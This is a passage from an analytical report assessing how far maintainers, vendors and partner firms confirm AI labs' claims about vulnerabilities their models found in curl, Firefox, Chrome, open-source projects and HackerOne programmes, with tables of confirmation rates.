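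This flaw is the best evidence from curl in Anthropic's favour. AISLE had 35 published CVEs in curl by mid-October, more than any other finder, but none was rated high severity. The report from the May scan listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and included no memory-safety flaws, so if the bug was already in the code, the scan missed it.

However, the flaw isn't good evidence about Mythos in particular. Stenberg credits Luna Tong of Anthropic, who used the company's OSS Scanner, and he could only presume that AI models were involved. He doesn't identify the model or say how much of the work Tong did.

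### 45 findings in one email

On 8 October, Anthropic announced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security and can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. The unreviewed findings have no 90-day disclosure deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding.

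Anthropic had tested an early version on 48 projects. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). It also warned that reports may overstate severity or misunderstand what a project tries to defend against.

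curl joined in late October. In his newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) gave the high-severity flaw as the reason. The first results arrived on 5 November, in an email with a subject line announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Each finding had its own report and code to reproduce it, and many had a suggested patch. The email also included 23 findings that Anthropic classed as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed when Stenberg described the batch.

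Anthropic had rated one of the 45 medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's initial verdicts.

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The five included the finding that Anthropic had rated medium, but curl's maintainers lowered it to low. The completely wrong finding reported safe code as vulnerable, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A tired maintainer who merged that fix without checking would have made curl less secure.

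### 11% or 91% correct

Five of the 45 findings (11%) were correct if only vulnerabilities count. If any real defect in the code counts, the 36 bugs bring the total to 41 (91%).

The 91% figure is the better measure of whether the model makes things up. The scanner did well on it, especially since no human had filtered the findings, and the result is fairly close to the 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The 11% figure is more useful for judging how many vulnerabilities a lab has found, because a lab that added all 45 findings to its total would be claiming nine times as many vulnerabilities as curl accepted.

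Stenberg similarly considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. Curl also confirmed a smaller share of this batch as vulnerabilities than its average for the year.

This comparison is less damning than it looks, for two reasons. First, the other reports weren't a purely human baseline, since by October Stenberg was writing that all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports from the last few months had involved AI to some extent. Second, a person had typically decided that each of those findings was worth sending. OSS Scanner deliberately skips that step, so the gap partly measures how useful human screening is.

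curl had also become stricter. It is gradually raising its bar for low severity, and now classes more of the unlikely or far-fetched problems as bugs. Some of the 36 might well have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring, but nobody has published a count under the old standard. The following week, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none of them, as Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November (2026) mentions. Eight is a small number, but it fits the idea that the stricter bar explains part of the low rate.

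In the earlier comparisons, Claude rated many flaws as high or critical, and maintainers disagreed about how dangerous they were. In this batch, Anthropic had already rated nearly everything at the lowest severity, and the disagreement was about whether these minor problems counted as vulnerabilities at all. The curl project's definition of low severity leaves a lot of room for judgement.

So it would be a mistake to apply the 11% to Anthropic's tens of thousands of candidates, or to the high- and critical-severity flaws in its April claim. Pogorelec reports far better figures for serious findings in other projects, 88% of which met Anthropic's criteria. But those figures come from Anthropic and rest on the judgement of testers, who don't bear the consequences of calling something a vulnerability.

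Labelling the findings differently would have saved curl's security team work. In September 2026, AISLE sent curl 160 problems it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, and stated that they were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September describes most of them as genuine bugs, which the team was fixing in whatever order it liked. When similar problems are labelled as vulnerabilities, the security team has to assess each one before it can treat it as an ordinary bug.

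### Verdicts that anyone can inspect

Outsiders can check curl's verdicts because of a policy that took effect on 26 October. Reporters now submit suspected flaws of low or medium severity to curl's public issue tracker on GitHub. Only those of high or critical severity stay private, on the platform HackerOne, where curl no longer pays for reports. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team was overwhelmed and hoped more people would help with the work.

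Each report starts with a tag marking it for assessment, which the team then replaces with one for medium, low or no severity. Anybody can comment, and the team will reconsider a verdict if someone makes a convincing argument against it (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026). The team also publishes a draft security advisory for each confirmed vulnerability before the release that contains the fix.

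Stenberg entered all 45 of Anthropic's findings into the tracker, including the ones curl later rejected. The batch is therefore better evidence than most of Anthropic's ledger, where candidates that the outside firms rejected don't have to appear. Anyone who suspects curl was too harsh can read the 36 reports classed as bugs, run the reproduction code and argue for a different verdict. A good independent check would be to have several security researchers rate all 45 findings without seeing curl's decisions, using both the old and new standards for low severity.

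The main drawback of this policy is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have a fixed version. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws, but it would be harder to justify for serious ones. He thinks reporters are unlikely to post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because they almost never understate their findings. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports the change and thinks other open-source projects should consider something similar, since they are also overwhelmed by reports.

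If many projects did this, outsiders could calculate confirmation rates without relying on the labs. But they would still learn little about the most serious findings, which matter most for claims of offensive capability, until fixes were ready.

### What the maintainers stand to gain

curl's maintainers aren't neutral judges of these reports. Their most obvious interest is in having less work. In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four vulnerability reports a week. During one stretch of October 2026, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October (2026).

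Curl's overloaded volunteers have good reason to classify a finding as just a bug, because a confirmed vulnerability takes more work. The team has to write an advisory, assign a CVE number and often add the fix to older versions. For the release planned for 9 December, it was adding 43 patches to three older branches (Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December, 2026). When Anthropic sent a second batch of 25 findings that week, all rated low, the team postponed them until after the release.

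Their reputation also gives them an incentive, though it is less clear in which direction. A long list of CVEs may look bad, and some maintainers sell support for curl. But their customers pay partly for secure releases, so dismissing a flaw that attackers later used would hurt their business much more than one more low-severity CVE. Stenberg had also publicly described the hype about Mythos as marketing, which gives him some personal stake in later results. This may have affected his judgement, but his team still took only hours to confirm the high-severity flaw that Anthropic reported.

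Curl's maintainers do accept some reports. By mid-November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's entire history up to May. Within two weeks of receiving the 45 findings, they had dealt with all but eleven of the bugs described, and that work supports the 91% figure.

The 11% figure is more open to dispute because it depends on a threat model that the maintainers can change. On 20 October, before the batch arrived, Stenberg announced that he would personally reject more reports of problems that don't hurt users or existing applications. He complained that AI models construct bizarre combinations of options that nobody would use, or find errors that any developer would notice immediately. Rejecting such reports seems a sensible way to protect the team's time. Giving these bugs CVE numbers would also create work for everyone who has to respond,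 without making anybody safer.

The curl maintainers can't see how most people use libcurl, and Stenberg notes that most of those users never tell the project. With billions of installations, a combination of options that looks absurd to a maintainer might still appear in some company's product, where an attacker may find it with the same kind of AI tool. The maintainers can test their code to judge whether a bug is real, but when they judge that it harms nobody, they are partly guessing about other people's software.

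The CVE system limits curl's power to dismiss reported flaws. curl considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but decided against it because a reporter could appeal and someone else could assign a CVE number. In principle, Anthropic could likewise appeal any of the 36 findings that curl classed as bugs. It has little reason to, since it generally defers to maintainers on severity and had already rated all or nearly all of these findings low.

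## Confirmation by parties with ties to the lab: Mozilla, Google and Trail of Bits

curl's maintainers had few ties to Anthropic when they judged its findings. Some better-known confirmations come from organisations that work closely with an AI lab. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had early access to Anthropic's unreleased model. The security firm Trail of Bits runs a bug-fixing programme jointly with OpenAI. Google owns the bug-finding system Big Sleep and also makes the Chrome browser, so it can end up confirming its own findings.

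### Firefox and Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free flaw. Three Anthropic researchers checked it, then filed a report with a patch written by Claude. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Anthropic says a Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash or knowing whether it affected security.

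Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, 22 of the bugs received CVE numbers, 14 of them for high-severity flaws, and the other 90 were less important. Some of the 90 were failures of Firefox's internal checks, which fuzzing also tends to find. But the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzing had missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* noted that the 22 were a large share of the 52 Firefox CVEs from that February.

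About 20% of the reports therefore described vulnerabilities. This rate can't fairly be compared with the 11% of Anthropic's November findings that curl accepted, because Anthropic had labelled all of those findings as vulnerabilities and made no such claim about the 112 crashes. Mozilla could also handle unfiltered reports more easily than six volunteers could, because it had paid engineers and each report came with a small test case they could run.

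### Why 271 fixes produced so few CVE records

On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla called the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

But Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 150 has only 43 CVE records. Three credit Anthropic's researchers "using Claude", but those flaws aren't among the 271, because Anthropic reported them separately. Anyone who searched the CVE list for Anthropic's name, as VulnCheck did in April, would have missed all 271.

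The 271 bugs are in three records that credit only Mozilla's staff and its fuzzing team. At the time, Mozilla gave each outside report its own CVE number but grouped the bugs it found internally. The three records contain 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), three Mozilla engineers attributed the other 45 to fuzzing, manual inspection and other AI models. They also broke down all the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. The figures of 37 below are approximate because Mozilla said only that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

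| How the bug was found | Fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

In 2025, Mozilla had typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month.

Mozilla has since stopped grouping these bugs and now publishes a separate advisory for each one, because it expects the CVE rules to change, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 CVE records for Firefox 159, released on 27 October. The number of fixes per release had roughly halved since Firefox 150, which would have had about 350 records under the new method, even though the published counts show a fourfold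 increase. Mozilla also began releasing new versions more often in September, so each one covers less time. CVE counts can therefore mislead even when the vendor and the product stay the same.

### What the code and bug reports show

Firefox is open source, so anyone can read the code changes that fixed these bugs. The bug reports are more useful because they explain each flaw and include a test case. Mozilla normally keeps them private for several months while users update, but in May it made 12 of them public early.

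One of the 12 concerns tables on web pages. Firefox stored a cell's height in rows as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535. The code normally enforced that limit, but a setting that stretches a cell to the end of the table bypassed it, so a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow the number. An outsider can build the old version of Firefox, open the test page, and check that it fails there but not in the new version. This test is much better evidence than a CVE record, and it doesn't require trusting Mozilla or Anthropic.

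Mozilla picked the 12 reports to cover different parts of the browser and described the selection as "somewhat arbitrary", so readers can't infer from them how good the other 259 are. Under Mozilla's usual practice, though, many of the others should be public by now, and outsiders could check a random sample of those.

They still couldn't confirm that Mythos found any particular bug, because the three CVE records mix its findings with those of people, fuzzers and other models. Mozilla would have to publish its logs, or at least a list showing which method found each bug.

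Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, but the high ratings are weak evidence about the model's ability to attack Firefox. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test whether an attacker could use a bug. If AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous type of memory error, Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. This makes sense for a vendor, because proving that a bug is harmless would take time away from fixing others.

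Several of the 12 published bugs are sandbox escapes, which let an attacker break out of the restricted process that displays a website. Mozilla let the model look for these by altering Firefox's code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken control there. A real attacker would need another flaw to gain that control. Mozilla notes that a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox.

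When in doubt, Mozilla presumes that a memory error is exploitable, while curl increasingly dismisses problems that depend on far-fetched conditions. Mozilla's low severity rating can even cover a safe crash, which curl might well call just a bug. Some of the difference between Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities and the handful that curl accepted must come from these rules, though Firefox is also a far larger program.

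### How much of the credit belongs to Mythos

In its May update, Anthropic cited Mozilla as an external tester and wrote that Mozilla had found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. The increase may not be due to the model alone, because the people running the search and their methods had also changed. Anthropic's researchers ran the February search with Opus 4.6, while Mozilla's engineers found the 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, using a system they had built on top of their fuzzing infrastructure. The system ran many copies of the model in parallel, each of which was assigned a file and could write and run test cases, and it filtered out duplicate findings.

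Mozilla had first used this system with Opus 4.6 and found what it called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. It didn't publish the number, which would help more than any other figure to separate the model's contribution from that of Mozilla's engineering. The order of the searches also put Mythos at a disadvantage, because Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier bugs.

*Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, a scathing blog post by flyingpenguin, compares Mozilla to a sponsored athlete who credits a drink for a fast run. Its best point is the missing baseline. The blogger also argues that three of Mozilla's claims can't all be true: that its earlier security work was rigorous, that 271 bugs survived it, and that only Mythos could have found them. But Mozilla never made the third claim. It gave its own tools about as much credit as the models, and it reported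 finding serious bugs with models that anyone can use. The criticism applies better to Anthropic's tenfold comparison than to Mozilla's account.

Mozilla could settle the question by running both models through the same system on a version of Firefox from before February, giving each the same budget.

### Mozilla's ties to Anthropic, and to its rival

Mozilla's main tie to Anthropic is access, since it got to use Mythos Preview before the public could and presumably wants early access to later models. The two companies also get publicity from each other. Anthropic cites the 271 as evidence for its model, and Mozilla can present Firefox as unusually secure. Neither mentions any payment. Mozilla doesn't say who paid to run the model, and if Anthropic did, that could be a substantial gift.

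Vendors are usually embarrassed to admit to flaws, but Mozilla announced the 271 flaws as a success, so its confirmation is a little less convincing. Still, it had little reason to invent bugs. Over a hundred people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla is unlikely to have given them that work just to help a partner's marketing.

Mozilla has also confirmed findings from Anthropic's main competitor. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known bugs to be more serious than people had thought. Mozilla's confirmation of OpenAI's findings makes it less likely that it is favouring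 Anthropic, but it could still be enthusiastic about AI bug-finding in general, which would help both labs.

An earlier OpenAI finding has more outside support. Mozilla (2026) credited OpenAI's Preparedness team and Bill Demirkapi with finding CVE-2026-8390, a high-severity flaw that it fixed on 12 May, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own began in Berlin. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the fix. If that is why they withdrew, several teams had probably built attacks on the same flaw. That would be good evidence that the flaw was exploitable, but it would also mean that OpenAI's model wasn't alone in finding it.

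### Google as lab, finder and vendor

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Its first real-world find was a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024).

SQLite's developers don't work for Google, so this is independent evidence that the flaw was real and that they hadn't known about it. It is weaker evidence that the flaw was dangerous, because the bug hadn't yet appeared in an official release and no ordinary user was exposed to it. As in other cases, the fix doesn't show how much help Big Sleep had.

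When Big Sleep finds a vulnerability, Google at first names only the affected software, then publishes the full report once the disclosure period is over. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities, including flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the image tool ImageMagick. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* described the batch as ranging from low to high impact. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* explained that the details would eventually go on a public issue tracker so that other developers could verify them.

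Google says that this tracker lists all of Big Sleep's publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Outsiders can use it to check individual finds, but not to work out how often Big Sleep is right, because it leaves out false alarms.

A Big Sleep find in Chrome would get much less outside scrutiny than the one in SQLite. Google would have built the agent and found the flaw, and it would also decide, as the vendor, whether the flaw is real and assign its CVE number as the CNA. It could also choose not to assign one, since vendors don't have to give CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves. Mozilla's engineers write that some browsers create no CVE records for such flaws, though they don't name the browsers.

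Most of Chrome's code is public, so outsiders could at least study the fix. But Google's AI researchers would like a long list of impressive finds, while its browser team would probably prefer a short list of serious flaws. Outsiders have no good way to tell which interest had more influence on a particular rating, so finds in Chrome should count for less than finds in other people's software.

A vendor's confirmation is more convincing when a rival lab reported the flaw. OpenAI says it found five exploitable flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that three were days old when Google fixed them. Google has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI, so a public Chrome advisory crediting OpenAI would be stronger evidence than one crediting Google's own Big Sleep.

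### Patch the Planet

On 22 June 2026 OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, which it runs with Trail of Bits. A Trail of Bits engineer asks a project's maintainers what they want help with, then spends a week searching the code with OpenAI's models. The engineer reproduces each finding, compares it with the project's documentation, removes duplicates and corrects the severity. The maintainers then receive a report and often a patch. The bug bounty platform HackerOne and Calif, which built the FreeBSD exploit, are also partners.

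The ties are fairly close. OpenAI supplies the models and promotes the results, and Trail of Bits committed its whole research organisation to the first phase. The two call it a joint initiative and don't say whether OpenAI pays for the engineers' time. The projects also get six months of ChatGPT Pro for selected maintainers and credits for using OpenAI's models. The free week of expert work is worth much more, and is probably a maintainer's main reason to stay on good terms with the programme.

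Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reported 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests, and 19 of the issues were closed with a fix. These figures exclude privately reported flaws, which probably include many of the more serious ones. By early November, Trail of Bits had raised its totals to 72 codebases and 2,055 issues. It had written patches for 679 of the issues, and maintainers had merged 472 of those patches.

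OpenAI's account of the first week is slightly more flattering to the model than Trail of Bits's. Trail of Bits wrote of "hundreds of discovered bugs", which became "hundreds of security issues" in OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a set of fuzzing tools in under a day, which Trail of Bits estimated would have taken an expert two to three weeks. OpenAI changed this to "at least several weeks".

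OpenAI was more careful than Trail of Bits in describing human help. Trail of Bits says the model had a narrow goal and no instructions on how to reach it, while OpenAI mentions that the engineers ran the model repeatedly and refined the prompts. So the outside firm's account isn't always more cautious than the lab's, perhaps because Trail of Bits also benefits if the project sounds exciting.

OpenAI's announcement also lists findings from its wider security work, such as 24 exploits that give an ordinary Linux user administrator access and 34 confirmed flaws in FreeBSD. OpenAI says its own researchers confirmed the FreeBSD flaws. Trail of Bits' promise of manual review covers only Patch the Planet, not everything in the post.

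### Whether a merged fix is better evidence than a report

A merged fix is better evidence than a report that a problem exists. A lab can send as many reports as it likes, but somebody responsible for the project has to read and accept a fix before merging it, and has to deal with any problems it causes.

A merged fix is much weaker evidence that the problem was a vulnerability. The first week's merged changes included new tests, automated security checks, corrections to a mathematics library and features that maintainers had been meaning to add. Trail of Bits acknowledges this: "Arguably, our best contributions are not even bug or security fixes." A maintainer might also accept a free patch for a harmless bug. For Anthropic's November findings in curl, a count of merged fixes would be closer to the 41 real defects than to the five accepted vulnerabilities.

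The best evidence in the programme may come from aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic. Trail of Bits privately reported eight problems in it, including one that could cause login details to be sent in reply to a request from the wrong site. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. Maintainers rarely act that quickly on problems they consider unimportant, and here they had no ready-made patches to accept.

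The November totals also don't show how many patches maintainers rejected. The 472 merged patches and the 207 still open account for all 679 patches written. It would be remarkable if 72 projects had rejected none, so Trail of Bits may leave rejected patches out of the count or list them as open. It describes the 1,376 issues without a patch as "confirmed" but doesn't say whether the maintainers or its own engineers confirmed them.

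There is no figure for how many findings the engineers discarded before reporting. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce "a high volume of false positives", and Trail of Bits found that without guidance the models rate everything as critical. The programme therefore shows what skilled engineers can achieve with these models, but it is little evidence of how good the models' unfiltered findings are, which matters to anyone worried about attackers who aren't experts.

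Trail of Bits also publishes praise from maintainers, without naming them in the quotations. One says the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in a project that had already been through an audit and many AI scans. Another says the findings were all correct and the threat levels realistic. These comments are specific enough to count as some evidence, but Trail of Bits chose which ones to print.

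### The comparison with company auditors

A company's auditor has a similar conflict of interest, because the company usually pays for the audit. Regulators mostly accept this conflict and try to limit the harm it does. US rules bar auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a public board inspects the auditors' work.

| | Mozilla | Google (Big Sleep) | Trail of Bits |
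|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early use of Anthropic's unreleased model | Owns the system | Uses OpenAI's restricted models |
| Money | No payment mentioned | Same company | Terms not disclosed |
| Who judges the findings | Firefox engineers | Outside maintainers, or Google itself for Chrome | Trail of Bits, then maintainers |
| Publicity | Anthropic cites its results | Google announces its own | Joint announcements with OpenAI |

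The three arrangements are weaker than a financial audit in that an auditor has to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, even if it is unfavourable. Nobody requires Mozilla or Trail of Bits to give an opinion on Anthropic's or OpenAI's claims, so they can publish only what went well. Trail of Bits is also checking findings that its own engineers helped to produce, which is closer to a company's internal quality control than to an audit.

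Mozilla has a practical reason to be strict that an auditor lacks, because its own engineers waste time on any false finding it accepts.

### Whether the ties help or distort

The best argument for these ties is that outsiders couldn't do the tests without them. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, and nobody would want it to give strangers details of unfixed browser flaws. People who know the code can also get far more out of a model. Mozilla had direct access and its own testing system, while curl got only a single scan by a third party. The two programs are too different for the number of flaws found in each to show how much access helped, but Mozilla clearly learned much more about what the model could do.

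The main worry is that partners will leave things out, rather than lie, and there is some evidence of this. Anthropic's partners had to keep their findings inside Project Glasswing until May, so in the first weeks the public heard about them mainly through Anthropic. Even in its May update, Anthropic gave only totals and selected examples. For instance, it said that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than human testers'. Anthropic didn't give the rate, and there is no public list to check it against. The gaps in Mozilla's and Trail of Bits' accounts, which concern the Opus 4.6 baseline, the cost of the search and the number of rejected findings, also mostly favour the labs.

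None of this shows that a lab suppressed an unfavourable result. Mozilla might have left out the baseline simply because it never kept a careful count. It also published some of the failures of the models it ran. Its logs showed many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared objects in the browser's main process, which a defence that Mozilla had added earlier stopped. (This was a convenient failure to report, since it made Mozilla's engineers look good.)

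Stenberg's case suggests that a project can criticize a lab without losing access. In May he publicly described the hype about Mythos as marketing, and Anthropic still let curl into its free scanning service in October. But curl is so prominent that excluding it would have looked bad. A small company that depends on a lab for work might reasonably be more cautious about criticizing it.

### Safeguards

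The easiest safeguard is to disclose the terms. Mozilla and Trail of Bits could state who paid for the computing and the staff, whether the lab could review a post before publication, and whether any payment depended on the number of findings. Readers could then judge how large a conflict of interest was, though disclosure wouldn't remove it.

Partners should also have a written right to publish negative results without losing access. They need to decide in advance what they will count, because otherwise a partner could have this right but never collect any negative results to publish. Trail of Bits could commit to reporting how many findings its engineers rejected and how many its maintainers rejected. Mozilla could do the same for each model it tries.

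A stronger safeguard is to have someone other than the lab choose the reviewers. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much the random assignment contributed. Factory emissions are also easier to measure than the severity of a browser flaw.

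For AI labs, a foundation or a government institute could hold the money and assign the reviewers. It would be hard to find enough qualified people who don't already work with a lab. Calif, for example, provided some of the best outside evidence about Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw and is now a partner in OpenAI's programme. Reviewers who are new to Firefox might also need weeks to understand a complicated bug that Mozilla's engineers could judge in an hour.

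Reviewers wouldn't have to check all 271 Firefox bugs. Someone with no stake in the result could draw 30 at random, now that users have had months to install the fixes. If the reviewers agreed that all 30 were real vulnerabilities, they could be about 95% confident that at least 90% of the 271 were too.

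## HackerOne, XBOW and paid triage of AI-found bugs

Companies lose money when they pay bounties for false reports, so they have a good reason to check reports first. In 2025 the startup XBOW used these checks to show what its AI system, also called XBOW, could do. The system reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform, though most of the reports behind the ranking probably earned no money. News coverage treated the ranking as a sign that AI could hack as well as people.

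### How a company judges a bounty report

Each company on HackerOne runs its own programme, with rules about which systems and types of flaw count. If the company has bought HackerOne's triage service, HackerOne's staff try to validate each new report and pass those they validate to the company's security team, which makes the final decision. In its *HackerOne Process*, GitLab asks its staff to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation and to work out the severity score themselves.

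The report then gets one of the labels defined in HackerOne's *Report States*. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets how many ranking points each label is worth to the finder.

| Label | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The company accepts the flaw and plans to fix it | +7 |
| Resolved | The company has fixed the flaw | Keeps the +7 |
| Duplicate | Somebody had already reported the flaw, or the company already knew of it | −5 to +2 |
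| Informative | The report is accurate but the company won't act on it | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible problem | −5, or 0 if the finder closes it first |
| Spam | The report doesn't describe a real vulnerability, or is abusive | −10 |

"Triaged" is a fairly strong verdict. Salesforce's *Achieve success with your vulnerability report* says that triaged means staff have reproduced the flaw and accepted it as a vulnerability, and that the company pays the finder at that point. But a company can still change its mind. HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* gives the example of a triaged bug that turns out to have the same root cause as an earlier one.

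"Informative" is the hardest label to interpret because it covers reports outside the programme's scope, risks the company has decided to accept, and sometimes confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains that curl now closes reports of minor flaws on HackerOne as informative because it handles them publicly on GitHub, so treating "informative" as "wrong" would badly misrepresent curl's record.

### XBOW's 1,044 reports

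XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* lists the outcomes of its reports up to June 2025. The listed outcomes add up to 1,044 reports, although XBOW gives the total as nearly 1,060.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending the company's review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

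Counting only the 130 flaws that companies had fixed gives an acceptance rate of 12.5%, which is too low because a company may need months to fix a flaw it accepts. Adding the triaged reports and excluding the 158 still awaiting a verdict gives 433 out of 886, or 49%. Including duplicates would raise the share to 72%, but that measures how often XBOW correctly identified a flaw, and slightly overstates it, because a duplicate of an invalid report also counts as a duplicate.

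The 49% seems the best estimate of how often XBOW found something that a company accepted as a new vulnerability. It may still be somewhat high. XBOW notes that most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which offer no bounty, and that these programmes acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it. XBOW's statement in the same post that programme owners confirmed "every submission" can't be right, because they or XBOW had closed 245 reports as informative or not applicable.

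HackerOne announced in spring 2026 that about 25% of findings across its platform were confirmed as exploitable. XBOW's rate was higher, though the two figures are a year apart and may define success differently.

XBOW also published severity ratings for its reports from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. It attributes these ratings to the programme owners. A third of the 885 reports were rated high or critical, but companies had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports in total, so at least 452 of the rated reports had not been accepted. The ratings therefore don't show how many serious flaws XBOW found.

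XBOW found at least one flaw that looked serious, a previously unknown vulnerability in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected over 2,000 machines. But in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on the platform's 1-to-50 scale for impact, and took this to mean that XBOW concentrated on low- to medium-severity problems. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples.

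### The people around the machine

XBOW's system attacks a website without anyone steering it, but people did quite a lot before and after the attack. XBOW's description of the system as needing "no human input" is therefore fair only for the attack itself.

XBOW's staff built software to choose targets for its AI system. The software read the programmes' rules, with some manual correction. One programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. The software also scored each website on features such as login forms, the technology it used and whether a firewall protected it, and grouped near-identical sites so that the AI system wouldn't waste time on copies. Someone then had to give the AI system a web address and sometimes login details. De Moor told CyberScoop that if a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers would adjust the system.

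When the system flagged a possible flaw, a separate program called a validator checked it. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser, so XBOW's validator opened the page in a real browser and checked whether the code ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, favours such checks because they don't rely on a language model's assessment.

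XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. De Moor put the system's false positive rate between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw, but XBOW didn't publish how many findings its reviewers rejected. The 49% therefore describes the system and its staff together. The staff also closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports themselves, which avoids the five-point penalty under HackerOne's current rules.

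### Nine easy bugs beat one great one

HackerOne's points reward volume more than they may appear to. Under the current rules, an accepted report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds between 10 and 50 more. The best possible single find in a paid programme is therefore worth 57 points. Nine simple flaws in programmes that pay nothing are worth 63. (HackerOne does exclude its most basic disclosure programmes from the ranking.)

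The size of the bonus depends on how the bounty compares with the same programme's average, so an unusually large payment earns as many points from a low-paying company as from a high-paying one. Reports closed as Informative don't reduce the finder's points. A finder who can produce reports with little effort therefore has an incentive to look for easy targets and submit anything that might pass, although HackerOne will eventually limit how many reports the finder can send if too many are invalid.

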